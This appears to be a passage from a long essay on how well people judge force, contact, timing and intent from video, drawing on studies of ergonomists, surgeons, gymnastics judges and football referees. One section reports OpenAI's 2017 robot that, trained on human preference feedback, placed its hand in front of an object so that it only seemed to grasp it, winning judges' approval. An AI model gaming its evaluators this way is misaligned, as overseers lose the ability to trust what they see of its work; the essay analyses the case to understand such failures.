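The eggs that Hammershøj and colleagues crushed belong in the third row, since their measurements imply a stiffness of about 100 newtons per millimetre. Doubling a grip from 2 to 4 newtons would move such a shell by 0.02 millimetres, less than a tenth of a pixel. A judge may also fail to notice that a robot is hovering just above a surface instead of pressing on it. Chest compressions are easier to judge in this respect because the chest visibly sinks.

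When a person lifts a box, the body changes posture to balance the forces on it. Pushing hard against a wall has a similar effect, since the person has to lean into it. In a grip, however, the thumb and finger push against each other and their forces cancel out. The rest of the body has nothing to counteract, so a person can squeeze twice as hard without moving an arm or shifting weight. Bingham pointed out that movement shows only the combined result of several forces unless each has its own visible effect, and in a steady grip the combined sideways force is zero.

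A judge can still look for indirect signs, such as a flattened fingertip, a tense forearm or a strained face, as some people do for a living.

### Ergonomists rating hand force

Forceful, repetitive work can injure the wrist and arm, so ergonomists, who assess the physical strain of a job, rate how much force workers use with their hands, often by watching them. Dahlgren, Liv and colleagues (2023), in *Correlations between Ratings and Technical Measurements in Hand-Intensive Work*, compared such ratings with recordings of muscle activity. They filmed 59 workers at eight companies for 15 minutes each, on 18 tasks from sorting mail to picking heavy goods in a warehouse. Electrodes on the forearm recorded the electrical activity of one muscle that bends the wrist and one that extends it, as a percentage of each worker's maximum.

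Four experienced ergonomists, working in two pairs, rated force from the videos on a scale from 0 ("nothing at all") to 10. The workers rated their own force on the same scale immediately after the task. The researchers used Kendall's tau to measure how closely the order of the ratings matched the order of the muscle readings. A tau of 1 means the two orders are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.44 means the ratings put 72 percent of pairs of workers in the right order, compared with 50 percent expected from guessing.

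| Muscle reading | Ergonomists | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrist bender: median activity | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| Wrist bender: time above 10% of maximum | 0.43 | 0.05 |
| Wrist bender: time above 30% | 0.44 | 0.09 |
| Wrist bender: time below 5% | −0.47 | 0.01 |
| Wrist extender: median activity | 0.11 | −0.10 |
| Wrist extender: time above 10% | 0.11 | −0.08 |
| Wrist extender: time above 30% | 0.26 | 0.02 |
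| Wrist extender: time below 5% | −0.09 | 0.01 |

(A negative figure is the right answer for time below 5 percent, because a muscle that works harder spends less time at rest.)

All four of the ergonomists' correlations for the wrist bender were statistically significant, but only one of those for the extender was. The best were about as strong as the correlations of 0.32 to 0.41 between the ergonomists' ratings of hand activity and the measured speed of the wrist, even though a video shows a hand's speed but not its force. One likely reason is that the tasks were so varied. Anybody who knows that moving heavy goods takes more force than using a pipette can rank many of the workers correctly without detecting any force in the video.

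The workers' own ratings were unrelated to the readings, which is stranger because the workers had felt the force. This does not show that people are unaware of how hard they grip. Each worker rated only one task, while each pair of ergonomists rated 28 videos and could compare them. One worker's "4" may be another's "2", and people also get used to their jobs. Dahlgren and colleagues add that workers may hesitate to report high strain for fear of the consequences. A fairer test would have each worker do the same task at several forces and rate each one.

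The muscle readings are also an imperfect measure of grip, because the activity of muscles that move the wrist may not closely follow the force of the fingers. An earlier study by Buchholz and colleagues, with 20 workers and four tasks, recorded a muscle that bends the fingers and did find a significant correlation with workers' own ratings.

When two people do the same task, an observer cannot use the task itself to judge which of them is exerting more force. In *Ratings of Hand Activity and Force Levels among Women and Men*, Dahlgren, Liv and colleagues (2022) studied 28 pairs, each a woman and a man doing identical work. The ergonomists rated the women's force at 3.9 on average and the men's at 3.1. The workers' self-ratings did not differ significantly between the sexes.

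The ergonomists may have been right. The women's grip strength averaged 60 percent of the men's, so the same task would take a larger share of their strength, and observers of lifting are sensitive to this. However, the difference remained when the researchers adjusted for grip strength, forearm length and hand span. The ergonomists could see whether a worker was a woman or a man, and they may have expected the work to be harder for women. The comparison did not include muscle readings, which might have separated the two explanations.

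Ergonomists often disagree about the risk of a task even when they have a good recording and use the same standard method. In *Reliability and Validity of Six Selected Observational Methods for Risk Assessment* (Nyman, Rhén and colleagues, 2023), 12 ergonomists assessed ten filmed tasks with six such methods. Each film combined two to four camera angles with a close-up of the hands, and the ergonomists could pause and replay it. They also had a sheet with information the films did not show, including the weight of the goods. Their agreement on overall risk, of which force is one part, had a kappa of between 0.15 and 0.45, depending on the method, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When they repeated the assessments at least four weeks later, they agreed with their own earlier verdicts only slightly better, with a kappa of 0.16 to 0.58.

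### Surgeons rating gentle handling

Surgeons have to use enough force to do the job without damaging tissue, and the forces can be tiny. Golahmadi, Khan and colleagues (2021) reviewed 45 studies in *Tool-tissue forces in surgery* and found that the average force was lowest in eye surgery, at 0.04 newtons, about the weight of 4 grams.

Examiners commonly mark surgical videos with the Objective Structured Assessment of Technical Skills (OSATS) scale. In the version printed in *Enabling single-site laparoscopy*, the lowest mark for respect for tissue goes to a surgeon who "frequently used unnecessary force on tissue" or damaged it through poor use of instruments. An examiner watching a video must therefore judge force by sight. The scale in *Development and validation of GLVS (Generic Laparoscopic Video Scoring System)* relies more on faults visible on video, such as awkward movements, the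 wrong instrument or poor traction on the tissue.

Viewers tend to think they can judge force by watching. In *Learning benefits of live surgery and semi-live surgery in urology*, the audience at a surgical meeting rated how well they could assess what they saw, from 1 (good) to 5 (bad). They rated their ability to assess the surgeon's respect for tissue at 1.8 on average, slightly better than the 1.9 they gave for timing and motion and for instrument handling. Nobody measured the forces, so it is unclear whether this confidence was justified.

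In *Robotic hepaticojejunostomy training in novices using robotic simulation and dry-lab suturing (ROSIM)*, Menso, Rahimi and colleagues (2024) studied twenty surgical trainees with no experience of robotic suturing. Each trainee used a surgical robot twice to sew an artificial bile duct to an artificial bowel. A sensor system recorded the force on the tissue every 20 milliseconds. Two trained raters, who did not know who was operating, scored the videos for gentleness and five other aspects of skill.

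In both rounds, trainees with higher marks for gentleness tended to use less force, so examiners can get some information about force from surgical video. The conditions were favourable because soft tissue stretches visibly when an instrument pulls on it and the camera was close to the work. Even so, the two raters' overall marks agreed poorly, with kappas of 0.20 and 0.16, and the researchers had to average them.

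The overall marks could also be misleading about force. Half the trainees had practised on a simulator first and half on suture pads, and then they switched. In the final test, the simulator-first group scored higher (3.3 out of 5, compared with 2.5) but more often exceeded 4 newtons, the level at which tissue damage becomes a risk. The overall mark includes five qualities besides gentleness, so a trainee could earn a good one through smooth and efficient movement. The pad-first group was not clearly safer, though, because its highest force was 152 newtons, compared with 20 newtons in the simulator-first group.

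Unusually, the trainees also had to judge force by eye, because surgical robots of this kind do not transmit touch. They had little more to go on than someone who watches the recording later. Brief peaks in force are especially hard to catch, since one that lasts for a single 20-millisecond reading can fall between two frames of a 30-frame-per-second video. Menso and colleagues warn that exceeding 4 newtons once may be enough to damage tissue.

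## Judging contact and depth: the robot hand that only seemed to grasp

Contact can be misjudged from a recording, though it should be easier to judge than force because a camera can show whether a hand is touching an object. A picture is flat, so a hand in front of an object can look much like a hand around it. In June 2017, OpenAI described a robot that won the approval of human judges by putting its hand in front of an object so that it only seemed to grasp it.

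The robot learned to grasp items from preference comparisons, as the backflipping robot had learned its task. It moved its hand between the object and the camera instead of closing the hand around the object, so on screen it appeared to be holding it. Training of this kind reinforces whatever people prefer, so the robot did not need any intention to deceive. To fix the problem, OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene to help the evaluators estimate depth.

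OpenAI described the case in two sentences and a short animation. It did not say how many people judged the hand or how often they mistook the false grasp for a real one. The company wrote that it had "addressed this particular problem", which suggests that the trick stopped working, but it did not say whether the robot then learned to grasp.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) credits the case to both OpenAI's post and the research paper by Christiano and colleagues, but the paper does not mention it. None of the paper's eight simulated robot tasks involves grasping. The closest is Reacher, where the goal is to move a green dot on a robot arm as near as possible to a red dot. That arm moves in a flat plane, so depth hardly matters. *AI Finds A Way* adds that the evaluators watched from a single perspective, which fits the animation but is not in OpenAI's text. The case shows that people can make this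 mistake, but not how often they do.

In the instructions for their other tasks, Christiano and colleagues told contractors to judge only events they had actually witnessed in the clip, and to expect many "can't tell" answers when a pendulum had swung off the side of the screen. Judges who see an empty screen know that information is missing, but a false grasp is probably harder to catch because the hand and the object are both in the picture, so judges think they have witnessed a grasp.

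More judges might not have helped. The paper's reward model assumed a 10 percent chance that a person answers at random, and random errors tend to cancel out over many comparisons. But if the camera angle misleads everyone, their errors all favour the same clip.

### How a gap disappears from the picture

Suppose a fingertip is 10 centimetres in front of a ball, on the line from the camera to the ball. A picture shows where things are from side to side and up and down, but not how far they are from the camera. The fingertip and the ball therefore appear at the same spot in the picture, and the gap between them isn't visible.

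Now move the camera in a circle around the ball, keeping it pointed at the ball. If the camera has turned by an angle θ and the real gap is g, then

apparent gap = g × sin θ

This assumes the camera is far enough away to ignore perspective. The rest of the gap, g × cos θ, still lies along the line of sight.

| Camera turned by | Gap across the picture | Gap along the line of sight |
|---|---|---|
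| 0° | 0 cm | 10 cm |
| 10° | 1.7 cm | 9.8 cm |
| 30° | 5 cm | 8.7 cm |
| 45° | 7.1 cm | 7.1 cm |
| 60° | 8.7 cm | 5 cm |
| 90° | 10 cm | 0 cm |

A judge may still not see a gap at 30 degrees, because the hand and the ball have width and can still overlap in the picture. In a rough model, the hand is a sphere 10 centimetres across and the ball is a sphere 6 centimetres across. If their surfaces are 10 centimetres apart, their centres are 18 centimetres apart. Their outlines separate when 18 × sin θ is more than 8, the sum of the radii, which means turning the camera by more than about 26 degrees.

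Smaller gaps require a view closer to the side. On the same model, a gap of 2 centimetres becomes visible at about 53 degrees, and a gap of 1 millimetre at about 81 degrees. To tell whether a robot is touching something or hovering just above it, a judge needs a camera almost level with the gap.

A camera at the side also loses depth, but in another direction. A gap that runs from left to right in the first camera's picture lies along the second camera's line of sight. Two cameras at right angles therefore compensate for each other, and if the hand hides a gap from one, the other will usually show it. An instructor filming chest compressions faces the same choice of angle.

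### What a single view keeps

Someone standing in the room would probably have noticed that the robot's hand was empty. Human eyes are about 6.5 centimetres apart, so each sees the hand against a slightly different part of the background. For a ball 1 metre away and a hand 10 centimetres in front of it, the two views differ by about 0.4 degrees, a little less than the apparent width of the full moon. Moving the head gives a larger difference. Near things shift more than far things when the viewpoint moves, an effect called *parallax*.

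A person watching a screen gets no parallax from a fixed camera. Both eyes see the same flat image, and leaning to one side does not reveal what is behind the hand. Other depth cues can remain, as the table shows for a ball 1 metre from the camera and a hand 10 centimetres in front of it.

| Cue | What a fixed camera keeps | What it could reveal about a false grasp |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion (one thing hiding another) | Which surface is in front, but not by how much | No finger passes behind the ball |
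| Shadow | Where things are above the table, if the scene has shadows | The shadows of hand and ball are apart |
| Relative size | Nearer things look larger | The hand looks 11 percent larger than it would at the ball's distance |
| Parallax | Nothing | Nothing |
| Shared movement | Whether the object moves with the hand | The ball stays behind when the hand moves away |

In a real grasp, the object usually hides part of some fingers from the camera. This sign of a grasp is least useful when the camera faces the back of the hand, because the palm hides the fingers anyway and a closed hand looks much the same with or without a ball in it.

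A shadow works like a second view from the direction of the light. If the light is directly overhead and the camera looks down at 30 degrees, two points 10 centimetres apart along the line of sight coincide in the picture, but their shadows on the table appear about 4 centimetres apart. But simulators don't always draw shadows, and a cluttered table can make them hard to match to the right objects.

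Relative size is a weak cue for an unfamiliar robot. An 11 percent difference is measurable, but to use it the judge has to know how big the hand should look at the ball's distance. The difference also shrinks as the camera moves back, to about 3 percent at 3 metres.

The white lines presumably worked by giving the judges something fixed to compare with the hand and the object, though OpenAI did not explain this. It is also unclear whether the original picture lacked information about depth or contained some that people could not read. If the simulator drew the scene in perspective, relative size was already available as a depth cue, and the lines made it easier to use.

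The best cue in a video is usually whether the ball moves with the hand. If the hand rises and the ball stays on the table, the hand was not holding it. If the ball slides along with the hand, the hand may only be pushing it, but a ball that leaves the table with the hand has some support. A roughly level camera records height well, so the judge can see a lift without knowing the depth. It is therefore better to ask the judge whether the ball left the table than whether the hand is holding it.

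The clips that Christiano and colleagues used were short, and a hand that stays still throughout a clip gives the judge no evidence from shared movement. When they varied the length, longer clips helped more per comparison but less per frame. They chose the shortest length at which people no longer spent most of their time working out what was going on. For a task in which a still picture can mislead, longer clips may be worth the extra viewing time.

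### Gymnastics judges and the iron cross

Practice at judging does not remove the effect of viewpoint. In the iron cross, a gymnast hangs upright between two rings with arms straight out to the sides. The arms should be horizontal, and judges estimate how far they deviate.

A judge directly in front sees the true angle. From further round to the side, the arms look shorter but their ends are just as far above or below the shoulders, so the slope looks steeper. If the arms deviate by an angle δ and the judge's position is θ away from the front, the apparent deviation δ′ follows from

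tan δ′ = tan δ / cos θ

Arms that slope by 10 degrees appear to slope by 11.5 degrees when viewed from 30 degrees off centre, by 14 degrees from 45, and by 19 degrees from 60. A judge sitting to the side has to correct for the viewing angle to get the slope right. Psychologists call this ability *shape constancy*, and it also lets people see a dinner plate as round when its image is an oval.

Plessner and Schallies (2005), in *Judging the cross on rings*, tested 40 gymnastics judges and 40 laypeople with photographs of athletes holding the cross. Several cameras took each set of photographs at the same moment, so only the viewpoint changed within each set. Participants estimated in degrees how far the arms were from horizontal. Half also estimated how long each picture stayed on the screen.

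The judges did much better than the laypeople overall. The extra task affected the laypeople's estimates but not the judges', which suggests that practice had made the correction less demanding. Even so, the judges made more errors the further the view was from the front. Plessner and Schallies used still photographs, and a judge who watches the gymnast move into the cross may have more information.

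Unless the photograph of the cross is taken exactly from the side, it still contains the slope of the arms, and anyone who knew the viewing angle could calculate that slope from the formula. The judges were failing to extract information that was in the picture. In the false grasp, the robot's hand is directly between the camera and the ball, so the gap between hand and ball cannot be calculated from their positions in the image alone.

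Judges can be more consistent when they view a gymnast at an angle rather than from the front. *Influence of angle of view on judges' evaluations of inverted cross* (Dallas, Mavidis and Chairopoulou, 2011) examined the same posture held upside down. Sixteen Greek judges viewed photographs of eight gymnasts from 0, 45 and 90 degrees. The viewing angle affected how close their estimates were to the truth, and the effect varied with how far the arms actually deviated. Their estimates were most consistent at 45 degrees.

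One possible explanation is that a slope looks larger from an angle. A 20-degree deviation looks like 27 degrees when viewed from 45 degrees off centre, which may make it easier to give the same answer each time. But a competition judge who sits off centre and does not correct for the angle could be consistently too harsh.

### What more cameras add

Gymnastics now has a system that does not rely on a single view. Ishikawa, Yasu and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the approval of jumping techniques on the balance beam*, explain that officials had introduced video review from fixed cameras, typically at the side, which can miss parts of the athlete's body. Fujitsu worked with the International Gymnastics Federation to develop a system that estimates the three-dimensional positions of the athlete's joints from several synchronised cameras. Officials first used it at the 2019 World Championships,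 and it now covers every apparatus.

Ishikawa and colleagues compared the system with five judges on a leap in which the gymnast arches her back and raises her rear foot to head height. They selected 46 borderline attempts, and the judges saw each one once, without replay. The judges agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.44. The system and all five judges reached the same verdict on 14 leaps. The system accepted all seven leaps that exactly four judges accepted, but only two of the nine that a single judge accepted.

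Some of the system's verdicts are puzzling. The rule requires the rear toe to be at or above the top of the head. The system accepted three leaps that every judge rejected, although it measured the toe as 1 to 4 centimetres too low. It rejected another leap, with the toe 3 centimetres too low, that every judge accepted. Fujitsu does not publish the system's decision rules, so there is no way to tell why. The system's measurements are therefore more useful than its verdicts for checking a judge, but they can't settle how strictly judges should apply the rule.

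A second camera can also help a machine judge a robot's progress, though the gain may be small on ordinary recordings. *AnyviewMeter* (2026) reports tests of models that estimate how far a robot has got with a task, such as stacking cups. One fixed camera filmed the robot from outside, and another was mounted on its wrist. When one of the models used either camera alone, its average tau for ordering the stages of the task was 0.844 to 0.849. When the researchers averaged its estimates from both cameras, tau rose to 0.869. Ignoring ties, this means the model put about 93 percent of pairs of moments in the right order with both cameras, compared with 92 percent with one.

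This probably understates the value of a second view for detecting false grasps. The recordings were demonstrations of the tasks, and the correct progress score rose with time until near the end. A model could do well by recognising how a normal attempt unfolds, without checking whether the gripper was touching the cup. The second camera would matter more for a robot that had learned to look successful from the first camera's angle.

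### When people judge contact well

People can still be very good at judging contact from video. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of simulated robot hands in *DexDuet* to copy a person handling objects such as a ketchup bottle or a box. Earlier methods mostly rewarded the robot for moving the object along the right path, but a hand can do that while sliding over the object or holding the wrong part of it.

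To measure this, Zhang and colleagues looked for stretches of six frames in which the person held a part of the object steadily, meaning that the hand's contact points shifted by less than 1 centimetre relative to that part. They then measured how far the robot's contact points shifted during the same frames. The score for each stretch is the share of thresholds between 0.5 and 5 centimetres that are larger than this shift. A shift of 1.4 centimetres scores roughly 80 percent, and a hand that is not touching the part scores 0.

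The researchers then tested whether people could see the difference. Each of 11 raters watched 24 videos with the human demonstration at the top and two robot attempts below it. They saw the whole demonstration at normal speed and answered, "Which robot handles the object the way the human does?" They chose the robot with the better contact score in 251 of 264 judgments (95.1 percent), and most raters chose it in every video.

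This was easier than judging the hand in 2017 for several reasons. The human demonstration showed the raters what good handling looked like, so they did not have to know it beforehand. The two robots moved the object about equally well, so the hands were the obvious thing to compare. Zhang and colleagues also picked only pairs whose contact scores differed by at least 10 points out of 100, and the typical difference was 17. Raters might do much worse on closer pairs.

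More importantly, these robots had learned from rewards that a simulator calculated, and the raters saw them only afterwards. The robot in 2017 had learned from its judges' feedback, which gave it many chances to find a pose that looked right to them. A test on the simulator-trained robots can't show how well people would judge a robot that had learned from their feedback.

The selection of videos also excluded anything like a complete false grasp. An unheld object does not follow the demonstrated path, so such an attempt would score badly on the object's movement and would not match its partner. The study included two extra videos in which one robot lost the object, to check that raters were paying attention. All 11 raters passed, as one would expect if shared movement is easy to see.

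The raters also may not have been judging contact. The robot with the better contact score was always the one trained with the full *DexDuet* method, which rewards a hand for pointing and spreading its fingers as the person did, as well as for touching the object in the same places. Raters who preferred the more human-looking hand would therefore have given many of the same answers. In three videos, both robots were trained with the reward for finger posture, but only one with the reward for contact. Raters still chose the robot with the better contact score 88 percent of the time, which supports the researchers' interpretation, but three videos is a small sample.

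The contact score also has limits. For most of the hands, the researchers counted a tracked point on the hand as touching the object if it was within 1.5 centimetres, so a finger hovering just above the surface could count as contact. In these videos, the object moved as it should without any artificial support, so the robots must have been holding it somehow. But for a still hand beside a ball on a table, the same measurement could record contact when there was none.

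### Is the false grasp an inverted gap?

Judging a grasp from a picture can be harder for a person than performing one. A person can pick up a ball in a second, but may be unable to tell from a picture of the back of a hand whether the hand is holding a ball.

The robot's case is less clear, because the pose it could easily produce only looked like a grasp. The judges' mistake shows that their view was inadequate, but not that grasping was easier for the robot than judging would have been for a person with a good view.

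A camera at the side would have changed the result, because anyone could have seen the gap without special knowledge. The simulator could also have helped, since to calculate how bodies move it has to work out which ones collide. The failure therefore came from judging the grasp from that particular view, not from grasping itself. The white lines support this, if they worked, because they changed the picture but not the task.

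Simulators differ in how directly they report contact. Zhang and colleagues found that the fast mode of one simulator, Isaac Gym, gives only the total contact force on each body, not which objects are applying it. They had to assign the force on each part of the hand to whichever part of the object was within 1.5 centimetres. Anyone checking judges against a simulator needs to know whether it reports which surfaces touch or whether this has to be inferred.

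A judge can be right that the hand is touching the object and still not know whether the grip is secure. Zhang and colleagues kept their robots running for 3 seconds after the demonstration ended, with the target position frozen. The hands trained with *DexDuet* kept the object within 5 centimetres of its final position in only 32 percent of attempts, compared with 16 percent for the earlier method. Training had rewarded them for following the demonstration, not for holding on afterwards. A judge could notice many of these failures from a single ordinary camera if the clip ran a few seconds longer, because a dropped object moves across the picture rather than directly towards or away from the camera.

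## Judging timing and intent

Footage from a single camera can fail to show whether a hand is touching a ball, but it shows fairly precisely when things happen, within the limits of the frame rate. At 25 frames a second, a runner moving at 8 metres per second covers 32 centimetres in the 40 milliseconds between frames. An error of one frame hardly affects a count of chest compressions per minute, but it can change a decision that depends on a single instant.

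### Offside and the gap between frames

Put simply, an attacker in football is offside if he is nearer the opponents' goal line than the second-last defender at the moment a team-mate plays the ball. A judge working from video has to find the frame in which the team-mate plays the ball and compare the two players' positions. If the attacker runs towards the goal at 8 metres per second while the defender moves away from it at 4, the distance between them changes at 12 metres per second.

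| Frames or readings per second | Time between them | Attacker moves | Distance between the players changes by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40 ms | 32 cm | 48 cm |
| 50 | 20 ms | 16 cm | 24 cm |
| 100 | 10 ms | 8 cm | 12 cm |
| 500 | 2 ms | 1.6 cm | 2.4 cm |

A judge who picks the frame closest to the kick is wrong by at most half the time between frames. Mather and Breivik (2020), in *Is the perception of intent by association football officials influenced by video playback speed?*, used clips from Hawk-Eye Innovations, which supplied the footage for video reviews. The clips ran at 50 frames a second, so for the two players above, the choice of frame alone could put the result out by up to 12 centimetres. Blurred outlines and doubt about where a shoulder ends would add to the error.

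At the 2022 football World Cup, FIFA used a ball with a sensor that took 500 readings a second. Direct measurement helps because a kick is abrupt, whereas a runner moves smoothly enough for a computer to estimate his position between two video frames.

Assistant referees judge offside live from the touchline and are often wrong. *Soccer Offside Judgments in Laypersons with Different Types of Static Displays* cites error rates of 26.2 percent for the 64 matches of the 2002 World Cup and 17.5 percent for 165 Premier League matches in 2007–08. According to *Cognitive processing characteristics of the advantage of assistant referee offside decision-making*, the World Cup figure covers 337 decisions, so about 88 were wrong.

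One explanation, which *Match Analysis of Soccer Refereeing Using Spatiotemporal Data* calls the optical-error hypothesis, is that the assistant is not standing exactly level with the defender. Suppose the assistant is a distance e nearer the goal line than the defender, with the defender d metres away across the pitch and the attacker a metres away. The attacker then looks level with the defender when his real lead is

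lead = e × (1 − a/d)

*Evaluating erroneous offside calls in soccer* examined 355 offside flags from one season of the German first division and found that assistant referees were 0.79 metres off the line on average. If the defender is 20 metres from the assistant and the attacker is 30, an attacker who is 40 centimetres onside looks level, and one who is level looks offside. If the attacker is only 10 metres away, the error reverses, and an attacker who is 40 centimetres offside looks level. Oudejans and colleagues, cited in the study, had observed similar illusions when assistants stood more than a metre off the line. A camera that isn't level with the defender has the same problem, so video reviewers have to allow for perspective when they draw a line across the pitch.

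The assistant referee's eyes also need time to move from the passer to the attacker. If that takes a tenth of a second, an attacker running at 8 metres per second covers 80 centimetres, and the assistant may flag a player who was onside when the ball left the passer's foot.

Watching a recording once at normal speed does not remove this difficulty. *Gaze Behavior of Referees in Sport* describes a test in which ten assistant referees judged 40 filmed situations. The five who worked internationally were right 83.5 percent of the time, and the five who worked nationally were right 74.5 percent of the time. The attacker was level with or behind the line in 30 of the 40 clips, so someone who never raised the flag would have scored 75 percent.

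### Why slow motion makes events seem longer

Slow motion gives a judge time to look at the kick and then at the attacker, because at quarter speed the 40 milliseconds between two frames last 160 milliseconds. Slowing an existing recording doesn't add frames, so the benefit comes from information in the original that the judge had no time to take in at full speed.

Slow motion works well for questions about what happened. In *The impact of video speed on the decision-making process of sports officials*, Spitz, Moors and colleagues (2018) cite an experiment in which assistant referees judged offside more accurately from slower clips. They also describe their group's earlier work with staged fouls, in which slow motion helped referees decide whether there had been a foul. It helped most at corner kicks, where several pairs of players may be pushing each other at once.

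The viewer also has to convert time on the screen back into real time, and people do this badly. In *Time and video speed perception* (Steinhof, Schroeger and colleagues, 2025), 177 people watched films of a woman shaking dice, pouring tea or lighting candles. They estimated how long the action had really taken, once in seconds and once by holding down a key for that long. The table gives their average estimates as a percentage of the true duration.

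| Playback | Answer in seconds | Answer by holding a key |
|---|---|---|
| Slow (43.5% of normal speed) | 134% | 114% |
| Normal | 83% | 72% |
| Fast (230%) | 78% | 63% |

When people estimated duration in seconds, they judged the same kind of action to be about 60 percent longer in slow motion than at normal speed. Their estimates at normal speed were too short, so slow motion did not simply distort accurate judgments.

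A viewer could in principle work out the real duration by multiplying the length of the clip by its playback speed, so that a 10-second clip at half speed shows 5 seconds of action. In slow motion, participants thought the clip was shorter than it was and the playback speed closer to normal. When Steinhof and colleagues multiplied each person's two estimates, the errors largely cancelled out, and the results were close to the real duration on average. But the durations people actually gave were one to two seconds longer. Evidently they either weren't doing this calculation, even unconsciously, or were adding something to the result.

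*Slow motion in films and video clips* (Wöllner, Hammerschmidt and Albrecht, 2018) found that people underestimated durations when they watched slow-motion scenes from films, ballet and sport. The finding that people underestimate the length of the clip itself helps reconcile this with the results above, because viewers can think a clip is shorter than it is and still overestimate how long the event in it took.

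Viewers make the same overestimate with basketball fouls. In *Slow motion bias*, Hüttner, Sperl and Schroeger (2023) showed 102 people four fouls from a college match at normal, half and quarter speed. Viewers were more likely to spot the foul in slow motion, but those who estimated its real duration in seconds gave longer answers at quarter speed. In an earlier study by the same group, this error disappeared when viewers knew exactly how much the clip had been slowed. In the 2023 study, this information seemed to help again, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

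Mather and Breivik cite research in which people who watched slow motion for a while began to see it as fairly normal, and then saw normal movement as up to 30 percent too fast. A judge who spends minutes on slow replays may therefore lose the sense of normal speed needed to correct for the slowed footage.

### Slow motion and judged intent

If an action seems to have taken longer, the person who did it seems to have had more time to think. This matters because a judge can't see intent in a recording and has to infer it from the movement and the circumstances. For example, two players can make the same late tackle, one going for the ball and the other for the ankle.

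Converse, Caruso and Burns (2016), in *Slow Motion Increased Perceived Intent*, tested whether playback speed changes how intentional an action seems. Their first four experiments had 1,610 participants and used either surveillance footage of a killing or broadcast replays of violent contact in American football. Participants who saw the action in slow motion judged it more intentional than those who saw it at normal speed, partly because they felt the person had had more time to act.

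Three of these experiments used the surveillance footage, and the fourth used footage of a forbidden helmet-to-helmet tackle, according to *Study*, a University of Virginia news article (Samarrai, 2016). People who saw the tackle in slow motion thought the player was trying harder to hit his opponent's helmet, had more of a plan to do so, and had more chance to avoid it.

The researchers then estimated what this might mean for a trial. Chicago Booth Review's *Slow-Motion Video Makes Juries More Likely to Convict* (2016) reports that they simulated 1,000 juries of 12 people from each group's answers. With normal speed, 39 juries were unanimous for conviction before any discussion. With slow motion, 150 were. This looks like a huge effect, but unanimity magnifies small differences. If a share p of people would convict, the chance that 12 people chosen at random all would is

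p × p × … × p (12 times) = p¹²

A 3.9 percent chance corresponds to about 76 percent of individuals voting to convict, and a 15 percent chance to about 85 percent, so a shift of nine percentage points among individuals is enough to produce the difference between the juries. Real jurors also discuss the evidence, which may weaken or strengthen their first impressions.

Telling viewers how much time had really passed made the effect smaller, but slow-motion viewers still felt that the gunman had had longer to act and still judged him more deliberate. Converse and colleagues tested the effect of showing people both speeds in four more experiments with 2,737 participants, and found that this also reduced the bias but did not remove it.

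Hüttner and colleagues found something similar with the basketball fouls. Viewers who knew the playback speed rated intent lower overall, but their ratings rose as much between normal and quarter speed as those of viewers who didn't know it. The rise was small, at 0.28 standard deviations, and half speed made no significant difference. Ratings of intent correlated strongly (0.57) with a feeling that the player had plenty of time, but not significantly with estimates of the duration in seconds. Perhaps people don't use their estimate of the duration when they judge intent, which would explain why correcting it helps so little. But viewers rated intent and available time together, and may have matched one rating to the other.

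None of these experiments can show which speed gives the right answer, because nobody knows how deliberate the shooting or the fouls were. People may see too much intent in slow motion, too little at normal speed, or both. Their judgments can't be right on average at both speeds, because the judgments differ and the event is the same.

### Do referees make the same mistake?

Referees have more practice than the public at judging fouls, and the rules often require them to judge intent. In football, for instance, deliberately striking someone is violent conduct. Spitz and colleagues showed 88 elite referees from five European countries 60 tackles from international matches. Each referee saw half at normal speed and half at quarter speed, and chose no card, a yellow card or a red card for each. Two former international referees had set the reference decisions with help from the chief refereeing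 officer of UEFA, European football's governing body.

The referees agreed with the reference in 63 percent of cases in slow motion and 61 percent at normal speed, which is not a significant difference, but they gave harsher punishments in slow motion. According to the researchers' statistical model, a typical referee had about a 6 percent chance of giving a red card for a tackle that deserved a yellow at normal speed, and a 13 percent chance in slow motion. Accuracy can stay the same when punishments become harsher, because the change corrects some decisions that were too lenient and makes some correct ones too harsh.

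Spitz and colleagues did not ask about intent, so the harsher cards may also reflect how violent the contact looked. Mather and Breivik asked 80 elite English officials about intent directly, using 60 incidents from leagues abroad so that no official would recognise them. The officials watched each incident twice before saying how heavy the contact was, whether it was deliberate, and what punishment it deserved.

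Their result did not match the earlier ones. The officials called 53.8 percent of incidents deliberate when both viewings were in slow motion, compared with 56.3 percent when both were at normal speed. The difference was not significant, and it went in the opposite direction from the one Converse and colleagues had reported. Slow motion made the officials more lenient about incidents that the referee on the pitch had punished with a yellow card, and more severe about those he had punished with a red. Mather and Breivik concluded that slow motion may help officials tell moderate fouls from serious ones.

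The two studies of referees are hard to compare because they prepared their slow clips differently. Spitz and colleagues showed the same action in slow motion as at normal speed, so the slow clips lasted four times as long. Mather and Breivik made every clip last six seconds, so their slow clips showed only a second and a half of action around the contact, while the normal ones also showed the build-up and the aftermath. A player's run towards an opponent may be the best evidence of what he meant to do, and leaving it out could have lowered the ratings of intent enough to hide any bias from slow motion. Alternatively, elite officials may resist the bias, as Mather and Breivik suggest.

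In 2019 the International Football Association Board, which sets football's rules, advised officials to use slow motion for facts, such as where a contact took place, and normal speed for the intensity of an offence. Spitz and colleagues likewise recommend normal speed for judging intent, but Mather and Breivik think the board could relax its advice. In their study too, agreement with a panel of senior referees was almost the same in slow motion (55.4 percent) as at normal speed (55.0 percent). Since neither team found that slow motion made decisions about cards more accurate, officials have little to lose by judging intent at normal speed.

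Replaying a clip at normal speed may have its own effect. According to the title of a study by Donnelly, Ryan and Nelson, repeated viewing affects judgments of spontaneity and preparation. iConnect's *Once and Again* (2024) reprints part of the study's summary.

### The camera's position changes judged intent

The camera's position can change how intentional an action looks, even at normal speed. Turner, Caruso and colleagues (2019), in *Body camera footage leads to lower judgments of intent than dash camera footage*, compared films of the same events from a camera on a person's chest and from one a short distance away, such as a police car's dashboard camera. In two of their eight experiments, one actor bumped into another, and viewers rated how intentional the bump was on a scale from 1 to 7. The ratings averaged 2.7 to 2.8 when the person who caused the bump wore the camera, and 3.3 to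 3.6 when the camera filmed that person from a short distance away.

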